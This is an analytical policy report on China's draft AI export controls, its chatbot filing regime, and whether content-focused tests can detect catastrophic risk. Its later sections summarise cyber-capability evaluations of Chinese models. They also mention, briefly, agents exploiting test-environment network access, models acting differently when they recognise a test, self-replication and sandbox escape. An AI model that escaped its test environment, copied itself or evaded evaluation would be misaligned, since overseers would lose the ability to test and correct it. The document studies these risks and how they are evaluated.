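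No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest used about a fifth of that, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk (2026). The 10²⁶ figure comes from American rules on AI, including a 2023 executive order by President Biden and California's SB 53. The threshold of two trillion parameters already catches four Chinese models: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It suits Chinese developers' methods better, because they are short of computing power and build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task. Such models take relatively little computation to train, so a test based on operations alone would underrate them. But a company could avoid the parameter threshold by making its model slightly smaller.

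The top-ten test is the vaguest. The ministries would look at public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, "or others", but they have not named any ranking they would accept, and rankings often place the same model differently. Because worldwide use counts, a cheap and popular model could qualify even if it were far from the most capable.

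### Kimi K3 under the draft rules

If the draft had been in force in July 2026, some exports of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have needed a licence because the model has more than two trillion parameters. Its first place on a coding leaderboard might also have been enough to require one. This assumes that Moonshot used no core or important data to train the model and that the model fell outside the ban on malicious-code technology.

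Moonshot's obligations would then have depended on how the model left China. This table follows the commerce ministry's answers to reporters and the analysis in National Law Review (2026).

| What Moonshot wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreign customers use Kimi K3 through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Put a lightweight version on foreign users' devices | No licence, though nobody has defined "lightweight" |
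| Run the full model on its own cloud servers in Singapore | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Give the weights to a bank in Singapore before publishing them | Ordinary licence |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Give the bank a copy after publication | No licence, because the weights are already public |

Moonshot would have needed an ordinary licence to give the weights to one identified bank, but only an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including criminals. After that release, it could have supplied the bank without a licence. Anyone mainly worried about misuse would want to require the ordinary licence for public release and the automatic one for the bank.

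It is still uncertain how automatic the licence would be. The ministry said that a company could basically export as soon as it had reported. But Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. The nearest equivalent, a licence for goods imports, usually takes ten working days. That is about as long as Z.ai's voluntary delay, but the ministry has not said that anyone would test a model in that time.

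Colville also points out that the ministry could later use the system to delay or block releases. It did something similar with rare earths in 2025, when its slow handling of ordinary export licences severely disrupted supplies to the rest of the world. He concludes that, for now, officials seem more interested in monitoring open-source releases than in obstructing them.

### Registration before the rule exists

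One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad and changes that put its owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the ministry imposing such a requirement when it published a draft revision of the catalogue.

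The company reports its identity, the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's purpose and approximate value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form also covers exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this part may be meant for open-source releases.

Within a week, on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, including the procedures for open-sourcing models and licensing them abroad. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent models and some it had not yet released, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, which cites Reuters. So the state now learns of at least some weight releases in advance, which the filing regime never required.

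The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval in its headline, but the post it quotes describes a registration. According to National Law Review, the interim registration is a notification and gives the ministry no decision to make. The CAC's filing is also only a notification in law, but the CAC has turned it into a form of approval by asking for more and more information. The commerce ministry could do the same with its registration, though nothing suggests that it has started.

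Some cases remain hard to classify. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that lowers the cost of running AI models. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft controls technology for running a top-ten model faster, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then first in one ranking of worldwide use. Colville could not tell whether it would need a licence. Anything already public when the new catalogue takes effect will be outside it, so publishing early has an advantage.

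The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Ding and Anderson still described the measures as a draft on 17 November. So did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, although the firm may have written it weeks earlier.

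### A safety control or a weapon in a trade war

The commerce ministry presents the AI controls as a safety measure. A spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use the listed technologies to attack infrastructure, and that the controls would "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Global Times' English wording, in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, 2026). The ban on malicious-code technology fits this description well. Colville lists self-replication and escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) among the abilities the ban covers. Both are standard examples of loss of control, and the ban would have the legal force that TC260's short-lived sentence on self-copying AI lacked.

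This ban would also apply to open weights. A company could not use an automatic licence to publish a banned model, because those licences are available only for technologies in the licensed group. The ministries would have to decide whether malicious-code technology includes general models that are good at hacking or only tools built for attacks. The broader reading might have prevented Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Under the narrower one, Z.ai would probably have needed only an automatic licence, since technology for finding software flaws is in the licensed group.

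Companies may already be reacting to the draft. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban. Other explanations are possible, especially for Alibaba, which had already kept one top model closed earlier in the year, probably for commercial reasons. American companies were also restricting their most cyber-capable models, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that such models would soon be able to do real harm. If the draft did contribute, then even before becoming law it changed what Chinese models can do, whereas the filing regime mostly changes the content of their answers.

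Most of the other entries, such as the restriction on exporting solar-cell technology, look more like trade policy. A place in the top ten is strong evidence of a model's commercial value but weak evidence of whether it could help someone attack a power station. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is a sensible way to protect a commercial lead, but a model that can help an attacker remains dangerous after a better one appears. The AI entries that Akin lists include translation software, but none covers models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, the danger at the centre of Huang Li's proposal. The biomedical entries ban exports of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but not exports of an AI model that could explain those techniques.

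Beijing added algorithms to its export-control catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing later used an investment review to force the companies to undo the deal. Under the draft rules a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the start-up had moved to Singapore first. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* (2026) defends the draft partly as a response to American pressure and complains about a Chinese AI video company that moved its whole team and technology to the United States. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), sees the draft as a signal that Beijing will act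 in industries where it is gaining an edge, even while its relations with the West are steadier.

Rivalry doesn't explain everything either, since a government that only wanted to keep its best technology from foreigners would hardly give automatic licences to companies that publish it. Beijing seems to want Chinese models used everywhere while it keeps the unpublished know-how, the companies and the power to stop a release. Chinese officials probably see less conflict between these aims and safety than a Western reader would. A model that can break into foreign networks is both dangerous and valuable, and ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called protecting intellectual property a matter of national security.

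However, the draft is seriously limited as a defence against catastrophic risk because it controls only what leaves China. Without an export licence, a company could still train a system that writes malicious code and escapes from its test environment, use it in its own offices and sell it to a customer in Shanghai. If the company never offered the system to the public, it would not need a filing either.

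## Whether Beijing enforces the rules when they slow its own companies

The rule that created the filing duty for chatbots is the best-documented case of Beijing weakening a rule for the sake of growth. Between April and July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) removed from its draft most of the clauses that Chinese developers could not have obeyed, but it kept the filing requirement, which makes them wait before launching a chatbot.

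### The April draft and the July text

This comparison takes the English text of the draft from *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) and that of the final measures from Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public (Article 2) | Only services to the public in mainland China (Article 2) |
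| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public (Article 6) | Only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Article 4) | Effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, depending on the service (Article 4) |
| Training data | The provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Effective measures to improve the data in these respects (Article 7) |
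| Correcting a model | Retraining or similar steps within three months, to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Prompt action, including retraining, and a report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Article 14) |
| Over-reliance | Measures to protect all users (Article 10) | Measures to protect minors (Article 10) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Article 11) | No ban |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Warnings, then suspension (Article 21) |
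| Services from abroad | No separate provision | The CAC can have them blocked (Article 20) |

Every provider would have immediately broken the draft's rule on accuracy, and officials would have had to choose whom to punish. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change to this rule as a shift from judging results to judging conduct. A company is no longer in breach for a false answer if it has taken proper steps to prevent one. The new standard is softer, but officials can apply it evenly, which they could not have done with the old one.

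The three-month deadline would also have been expensive. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023), companies would have had to retrain models outside their normal schedule, including old models still in use. Open-source developers would have found this especially hard and might have released fewer models.

Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, consider the narrower scope of the final rules the most significant change from the draft. The change may have been smaller than it looks in English, because the draft already mentioned services to the public, and a lawyer could read the Chinese sentence as covering development only where it led to such a service. The final text settled that ambiguity in the companies' favour. The narrower filing duty has made even less difference, since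 it still applies to practically every public chatbot.

The same is true of two other apparent concessions. The Library of Congress' *China* lists real-name registration of users among the deletions, but the deep synthesis rules already required providers to verify users' identities. It also reports that providers are no longer responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, although Article 7 still requires them to use lawful ones.

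Some rules became stricter. The content rules now apply to users as well as providers, and they also ban content that harms the nation's image. Sun and Zeng think inspectors also gained the right to see the actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions.

Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the Party is willing to compromise on internal security to lead in AI. The changes support a weaker conclusion, because the CAC kept its bans on political content and its review before launch. It dropped a requirement to guarantee truthful content, a deadline, and a fine too small to matter to Baidu.

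### Who asked for the changes

Chinese AI policy experts responded to the draft with what Singer and Sheehan call "unprecedented pushback", holding roundtables and publishing articles proposing specific amendments. Companies were more discreet. Baidu, which was already testing Ernie Bot, lobbied privately for similar changes. Sun and Zeng also mention input from Xiaomi, four companies known for image recognition (SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk), and research institutes linked to the industry ministry.

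The CAC published the draft alone, but six other agencies also signed the final version. The planning commission signed second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures on a major regulation is one measure of a Chinese ministry's influence. The China Project expected the science ministry to act as another counterweight to the CAC, whose mandate was security and control of information.

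Bargaining of this kind is normal. Sheehan's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes how a CAC draft circulates among the agency's own bureaus, then goes to other ministries, the public, and the ministries again. The CAC has limited in-house technical and legal expertise on AI, and more than a hundred outside experts may advise it on a single regulation. The process can also make a rule tougher. When the market regulator joined the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, very probably at the regulator's request.

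The negotiations were private, so all these accounts infer the reasons for the 2023 changes from the text and from what participants said in public. But the CAC seems to have given way quickly. It closed the public consultation on 10 May and, according to Sun and Zeng, approved the final version internally on 23 May.

However, the April draft was never binding. In 2023 Beijing declined to impose a burdensome rule, which is weaker evidence of leniency than failing to enforce an existing one. Angela Zhang reads the final text as a strong signal in favour of growth, but acknowledges that measures labelled "interim" are a weak long-term commitment.

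### Control and growth since 2017

Singer and Sheehan see the softening of 2023 as part of a longer cycle. China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they think the country is technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. The economy affects policy in the same way, because the government can better tolerate harm to its companies when growth is healthy.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
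|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in important fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on platforms; rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; delay of a general AI law |
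| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Still weak | Early signs of renewed control |

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 shows how much damage to its own companies Beijing will accept. Regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute in November 2020. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated DiDi and crippled the for-profit tutoring industry. According to Angela Zhang, the first measures alerted the whole bureaucracy, so agencies responsible for banking, competition, data security and education joined in.

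The crackdown fits the economic half of the theory less well. It began in 2020, when growth was even lower than the 3.1% that helps explain the softening after 2022. China was recovering quickly from its first lockdowns by the end of 2020, so its leaders may well have felt confident. But outsiders judge leaders' confidence partly by the policies it is supposed to explain, so the theory is hard to refute.

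Control of content also seems to follow the cycle much less closely. In April 2018, in the middle of the permissive period, the authorities had ByteDance's news app Toutiao temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for inappropriate content, then required it to combine its algorithms with human oversight. Five years later, the CAC wrote its strict April draft when the economy was in a slump and ChatGPT had already embarrassed Chinese developers. The CAC later relaxed because other parts of the government and the companies made it, and evidently not just because the country felt weak.

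Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have relaxed a little because they had come to see chatbots as less dangerous, a reason that has little to do with growth. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less political damage than a viral post.

### The general AI law

China delayed its planned AI law as part of its turn towards growth and kept making small changes to existing rules instead, according to Singer and Sheehan. The State Council had listed a draft of the law among its priorities on 31 May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), and The China Project expected a first draft in late 2024. Members of the national legislature proposed an AI law again in June 2025, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* still found no comprehensive law in January 2026, and experts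 circulated their own drafts that year.

The delay is consistent with a fear of burdening companies, but a general law would not necessarily have been stricter. The 2025 proposal combined risk regulation with support for innovation and clearer legal duties. Without a law, companies have fewer formal obligations, but officials are also freer to change the rules quickly. The law had still not passed a year after R1 appeared in January 2025, so recovered confidence was not enough to get it passed.

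### Tighter rules since 2025

For the first time since 2017, Singer and Sheehan's two forces pulled in opposite directions because Chinese AI companies looked strong while the economy was weak. Their theory makes no clear prediction for such a period, and the record so far is mixed.

Officials tightened control over DeepSeek soon after its success. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports. These measures protect DeepSeek as a national asset and do nothing to slow its products. The same is true of much of the commerce ministry's export proposal. The 2025 labelling rules do place a burden on companies, though a small one.

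The rules for companion chatbots are a better test. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as Xingye, a popular app from the start-up MiniMax. The December 2025 draft told companies not to design products to replace social contact, and analysts quoted in The Star thought several provisions would be technically hard to follow. The CAC and four other agencies still issued final rules on 10 April 2026, according to a University of Cologne blog.

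Platforms complied quickly, which distressed some users. Just Security describes people mourning AI personas they had modelled on dead relatives and trained for years, and others angry that a companion they had come to see as a lover would disappear in ten days. Some parents were relieved. The rules also address dependence among adults again, after the 2023 text had narrowed that concern to minors.

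If Angela Zhang is right, Beijing should be lenient outside political speech, but here it imposed a costly rule mainly because it was worried about emotional dependence. That counts against her argument, though perhaps not heavily. Companion apps contribute little to China's technological competition with the United States, and the tutoring companies that Beijing crippled in 2021 also contributed little. Officials seem more willing to sacrifice a popular consumer product than a capability they consider strategic, and a strict rule on catastrophic risk would affect strategic capabilities.

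### What compliance costs

The evidence points fairly consistently to several months for a filing, but it is imprecise. Angela Zhang cites lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, who found the security assessment more demanding than older ones for online services and said it took considerable time. Like the consultancies, these lawyers sell compliance advice, and no source gives an average based on a known set of applications.

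The staff time required has to be estimated from the 2025 standard. For a text-only model, people must check at least 4,000 training documents for banned content, another 4,000 for personal information and 1,000 of the model's answers. If each item takes two minutes, which is only a guess, Kapok, the hypothetical company in Guangzhou, needs 300 hours of reading, or seven and a half weeks of one person's work. It also has to write the test questions, compile the keyword list, repeat any round it fails and pay people to monitor the service after launch. The expense would be trivial for Baidu but noticeable for a start-up with ten employees.

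The companion rules may burden companies more. They leave much of the detail to standards bodies, and a Carnegie Endowment commentary of February 2026 warned that if the standard-setting went badly, companies would face both vague rules and overly prescriptive demands.

The effect on model quality is the hardest to establish. Filtering removes training data, and a company that fears failing the review has reason to make its model too cautious. But any harm the content rules did to DeepSeek's R1 did not prevent it from performing about as well as leading American models, after Chinese developers had spent 17 months under the Interim Measures. Singer and Sheehan mention a shortage of advanced chips, not regulation, as a possible reason for delay to DeepSeek's next model. Comparing the same model before and after a company adjusted it for filing would measure the effect directly, but companies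 have little reason to publish such a comparison.

Regulation may also have discouraged investors. Angela Zhang writes that the CAC's early intervention had made them extremely wary of Chinese AI before the softer rules appeared. Even after those rules, venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50% lower than a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty as well as regulation, so the filing system's share of it is unknown.

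### Why companies put up with the wait

The threat of losing the market is enough to explain why a single large company doesn't launch early, but not why Chinese companies, which lobbied successfully against other parts of the draft, have put up with the filing requirement for more than three years. One possible reason is that their domestic competitors have to wait too, and another is that foreign competitors can't take their customers in the meantime.

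Suppose Kapok and a rival in Beijing both finish a chatbot in January, and filing takes each until May. Both lose four months of revenue, but neither gains on the other. If only Kapok had to wait, its rival would have the market to itself for four months and might keep many of the users it gained. If both had to wait while ChatGPT was freely available, OpenAI would gain the same advantage over both. So equal treatment protects Kapok only from rivals that must also file.

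The delays are unequal. In 2023 ByteDance's Doubao spent far less time in limited testing than Ernie Bot did. A company that fails its first audit falls behind one that passes, and thousands of small services have apparently launched without waiting. But the main competitors all face the same procedure and none can pay to avoid it, which probably makes the burden easier to accept.

Protection from foreign companies is better documented. Singer and Sheehan write that regulation and censorship actively shielded Chinese technology companies from their main Western competitors in their home market while they were growing. Article 20 of the Interim Measures extended that protection to generative AI. American companies also contribute to it. Sun and Zeng note that ChatGPT does not accept registrations from users in China, though people could buy foreign accounts on the black market and logins soon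 appeared on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. A mass market could not develop through such workarounds.

The filing requirement also covers roughly the same market that is protected from foreign competition. Kapok has to wait before it serves the mainland public, which foreign chatbots can barely reach, but not before it sells to customers in Singapore, where it competes with American companies, or installs a model for a Chinese business's own staff. The China Project expected this exempt business market to remain open to foreign suppliers.

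Beijing may be unwilling to slow its companies wherever foreigners could overtake them, which would explain this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the CAC is concerned with public opinion in China. Either way, Chinese companies have not had to show that they would accept a long wait in an open market.

### Rivalry between states

Some people argue that competition between states limits how strict AI rules can be more than competition between companies does. A government can deal with competition among its own companies by making them all wait, but it can't make foreign companies wait. The Chinese case supports the point about domestic companies well, since the CAC held Baidu and ByteDance to the same requirement even though they are fierce rivals.

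The evidence that Beijing enforces its rules when they slow its own companies is weaker. It softened them within months of two shocks from the United States, the release of ChatGPT and the chip export controls of October 2022. Angela Zhang thinks the controls, which were intended to hold back Chinese AI, also made the government less willing to regulate it strictly. Singer and Sheehan add that the controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied, but nobody in Beijing could know that in late 2022.

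But the economic slump came at the same time and pushed policy in the same direction. Youth unemployment would have given officials a reason to go easy on a promising industry even without American competition. Companies mattered too, because the 2023 changes followed their lobbying. Fear of falling behind America may have been most useful as an argument for Baidu and the planning commission to make against the CAC.

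China also kept its political content rules almost unchanged despite its rivalry with America, so the rivalry limits only the rules that China's leaders are willing to trade away. If they came to see catastrophic risk as they see subversion, they might act on it even while competing with America.

The harm to China from such a rule would depend heavily on whether it restricted the release of models or their development. An extra test for dangerous capabilities at filing might delay a Chinese chatbot's public launch by some weeks, in a market that American companies can't easily enter, and developers could keep training the next model while they waited. A rule that stopped them from training a more capable model, or from using it to speed up their own research, would directly cause China to lose ground to the United States. Beijing has not yet imposed a rule of that kind on its AI companies,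 so its record of enforcing the filing requirement is little evidence of whether it would.

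## Whether tests built for content can detect catastrophic risk

An extra test at filing would be worth the delay only if it could detect catastrophic risk. The tests in the 2025 standard could not, because they score a model's answers to short questions on forbidden subjects. The procedure around those tests is easier to adapt, and James Zhang's group base their proposal mainly on it.

### What would carry over

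| Part of the regime | What it does now | What catastrophic risk would require |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Removes banned content | The same step, with software that also looks for dangerous biology or attack code |
| Testing before launch | Makes the company wait while officials examine the model | Different tests, and an earlier date for models that a company uses internally |
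| Test account without filters | Shows officials the model's own answers | Tools, computing power and time for the model to attempt long tasks |
| Named responsible people | Nothing since 2025. TC260's 2024 document made three people sign an in-house assessment | Signatures again, this time covering capabilities |
| Incident reports | Tell the authorities about illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents | Reports of near misses during training and testing |
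| Power to suspend | Stops a public service | Power over models in internal use. Nobody can recall published weights |

Data filtering is useful, but the check on it is poor. Suppose the 50 million documents of Kapok, a hypothetical company in Guangzhou, include 1,000 papers with detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. If people read a random sample of 4,000 documents, they have a 92% chance of seeing none of these papers. Even if they found all 1,000, the papers would make up only 0.002% of the collection, and the standard tolerates up to 4% bad material in the sample. The filter that Kapok has to run over all its data could find the papers, but only if someone configured it to look for them, and none of the 31 risks describes them.

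Incident reporting needs less change. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. He also read Chinese developers' technical papers for signs of trouble. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed the developer's own systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation. A regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about the crashes, but a company could reasonably decide they were not serious enough to report.

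### What a model says and what it can do

A refusal is often a success in a content test, but it is closer to missing data in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore measured the capabilities of leading American models with their external filters switched off, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

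One of CAISI's main tests is ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University that have little in common with exam questions. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of a software engine used in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running any code an attacker wants.

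Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. A model could finish all 32 steps without writing a sentence a censor would object to.

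The computing for such a test is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have much more trouble finding people who can build a realistic network and tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tester set it up badly.

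China has some people who can test for catastrophic risk, but they mostly work outside the filing regime. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, recommends CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, as a partner on evaluations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's official counterpart to the institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently as of June 2025.

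CAICT's early work also shows how easily testers can treat loss of control as a question of content. Its Fangsheng platform apparently checked models' answers for "appeals for rights" and anti-human inclinations. But a harmless model could demand rights in a poem, and a model that never mentions rights could still hide its mistakes from the people supervising it. CAICT has since added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The usefulness of these additions depends on whether CAICT tests what models do or only asks them about it.

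Capability evaluations have weaknesses of their own. UK AISI's RepliBench tests skills that a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI acknowledges that a model with a perfect score might still be unable to copy itself in the real world, or might never try. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this makes testing before release less reliable. A regulator that adopted these evaluations would still have to decide what score was too dangerous, with much less experience than it has with political speech.

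### One reply in 10,000

The standard's samples are too small to find rare behaviour, even if the questions covered the right dangers. Suppose Kapok's model does something seriously harmful in one reply out of 10,000. If Kapok's human judges check 1,000 replies, they have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no harmful replies.

| Questions asked | Chance of never seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
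| 1,000 (the minimum that people must judge) | 90% |
| 2,000 (with the minimum that software must judge) | 82% |
| 20,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 70,000 | 0.1% |

If a chatbot receives a million questions a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 questions would appear about 100 times a day. Testers would need around 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the Wall Street Journal's figure of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions in 2024 is accurate, some companies were running tests of roughly the right size, but most of their questions were surely not about weapons.

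The table also favours the test by assuming that the questions resemble what users ask and that each reply is an independent draw. However many questions it included, the test would miss a behaviour that appears only on a subject missing from the question bank, or only after hours of work with software tools.

Even if the behaviour appeared once in testing, Kapok would not fail for it, because the standard allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. This tolerance is sensible for offensive text. One insulting or politically embarrassing answer does limited harm, ten do roughly ten times as much, and the company can apologise and retrain the model. Requiring perfection would force companies to make their chatbots refuse almost everything, which the standard also tries to prevent.

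Weapons are different because a single success can cause most of the harm. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the prompts that it should refuse. If 1,000 people asked a model for help with a biological weapon and it refused 95% of them, 50 would get an answer. Most of them probably couldn't use it, but the outcome would depend on the most capable of the 50, not the average. If people lost control of an AI system, that one failure might leave nobody able to correct the next.

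A regulator could require that a model never fail, but it couldn't verify this by asking questions. If a model gave 30,000 harmless replies in a row, testers could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one reply in 10,000. Capability evaluations partly avoid this problem. If skilled testers with good tools make a serious effort and still cannot get a model to do something dangerous, how often it would agree to try matters much less.

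### The long-term risks in the drafts

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the first draft of the national standard, from May 2024, omitted TC260's sentence from earlier that year on deception, self-copying and weapons. The final text also omits it.

The committee has not publicly explained the deletion. It may have decided that the subject belonged in its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared that September. The sentence would also have fit poorly in a standard where every item is graded, because officials can't easily grade whether a company is paying attention. The companies that helped draft the standard may also have objected, but no public record shows that they did.

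Whatever the reason, the concern moved from the document officials use in filing to one that no company has to follow. The main loss was a starting point, a sentence to which a later committee could have added test questions and a pass mark.

The English translation shows the same emphasis. A note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains that the translators mostly rendered *anquan* as "safety" because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, with less attention to deliberate abuse and sabotage. Using a model to seek a weapon is deliberate abuse, so a test for that danger has to assume that someone is trying hard to make the model fail.

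A careful company can do more than the rules require. Kapok needs at least 50 test questions on terrorism and 20 prompts on the subject that its model must refuse, and it could use some of them to ask about pathogens and explosives. The question bank would then provide a useful measure of whether the model refuses obvious requests for help with weapons. But another company could comply equally well by filling the same section with questions about extremist slogans.

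### How Chinese models did in outside tests

Chinese developers publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Companies may well test privately, so the count measures openness more than safety, but outsiders still have to rely mostly on tests run by third parties. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

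The broadest of these come from Concordia AI, the Chinese social enterprise. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere for capability and safety on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI summarised its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

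Many of Concordia AI's tests are question banks, which shows that the format can be useful when the questions cover the right subject. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. China's standard requires models to refuse 95% of its forbidden political prompts. At least 85% of the models would have failed if that threshold had applied to the biology prompts. These figures cover American and Chinese models together, so they describe an industry-wide problem. In tests of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, however, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

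In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since Concordia AI had just launched a second version of the platform.

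GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, is the Chinese model that outsiders have examined most closely. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found it only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

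CAISI's result was more mixed because it tested refusals in two ways. It first gave GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. The model had learned to refuse requests that sounded malicious, but not attack work that wasn't described that way. A content test would have recorded only the first result.

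The government institutes also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives details of the second test.

| Evaluator | Model | Test | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks of building an attack on flawed software | Refused none |
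| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks, five attempts each, and simulated networks | Safeguards barely affected the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused |
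| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at either |

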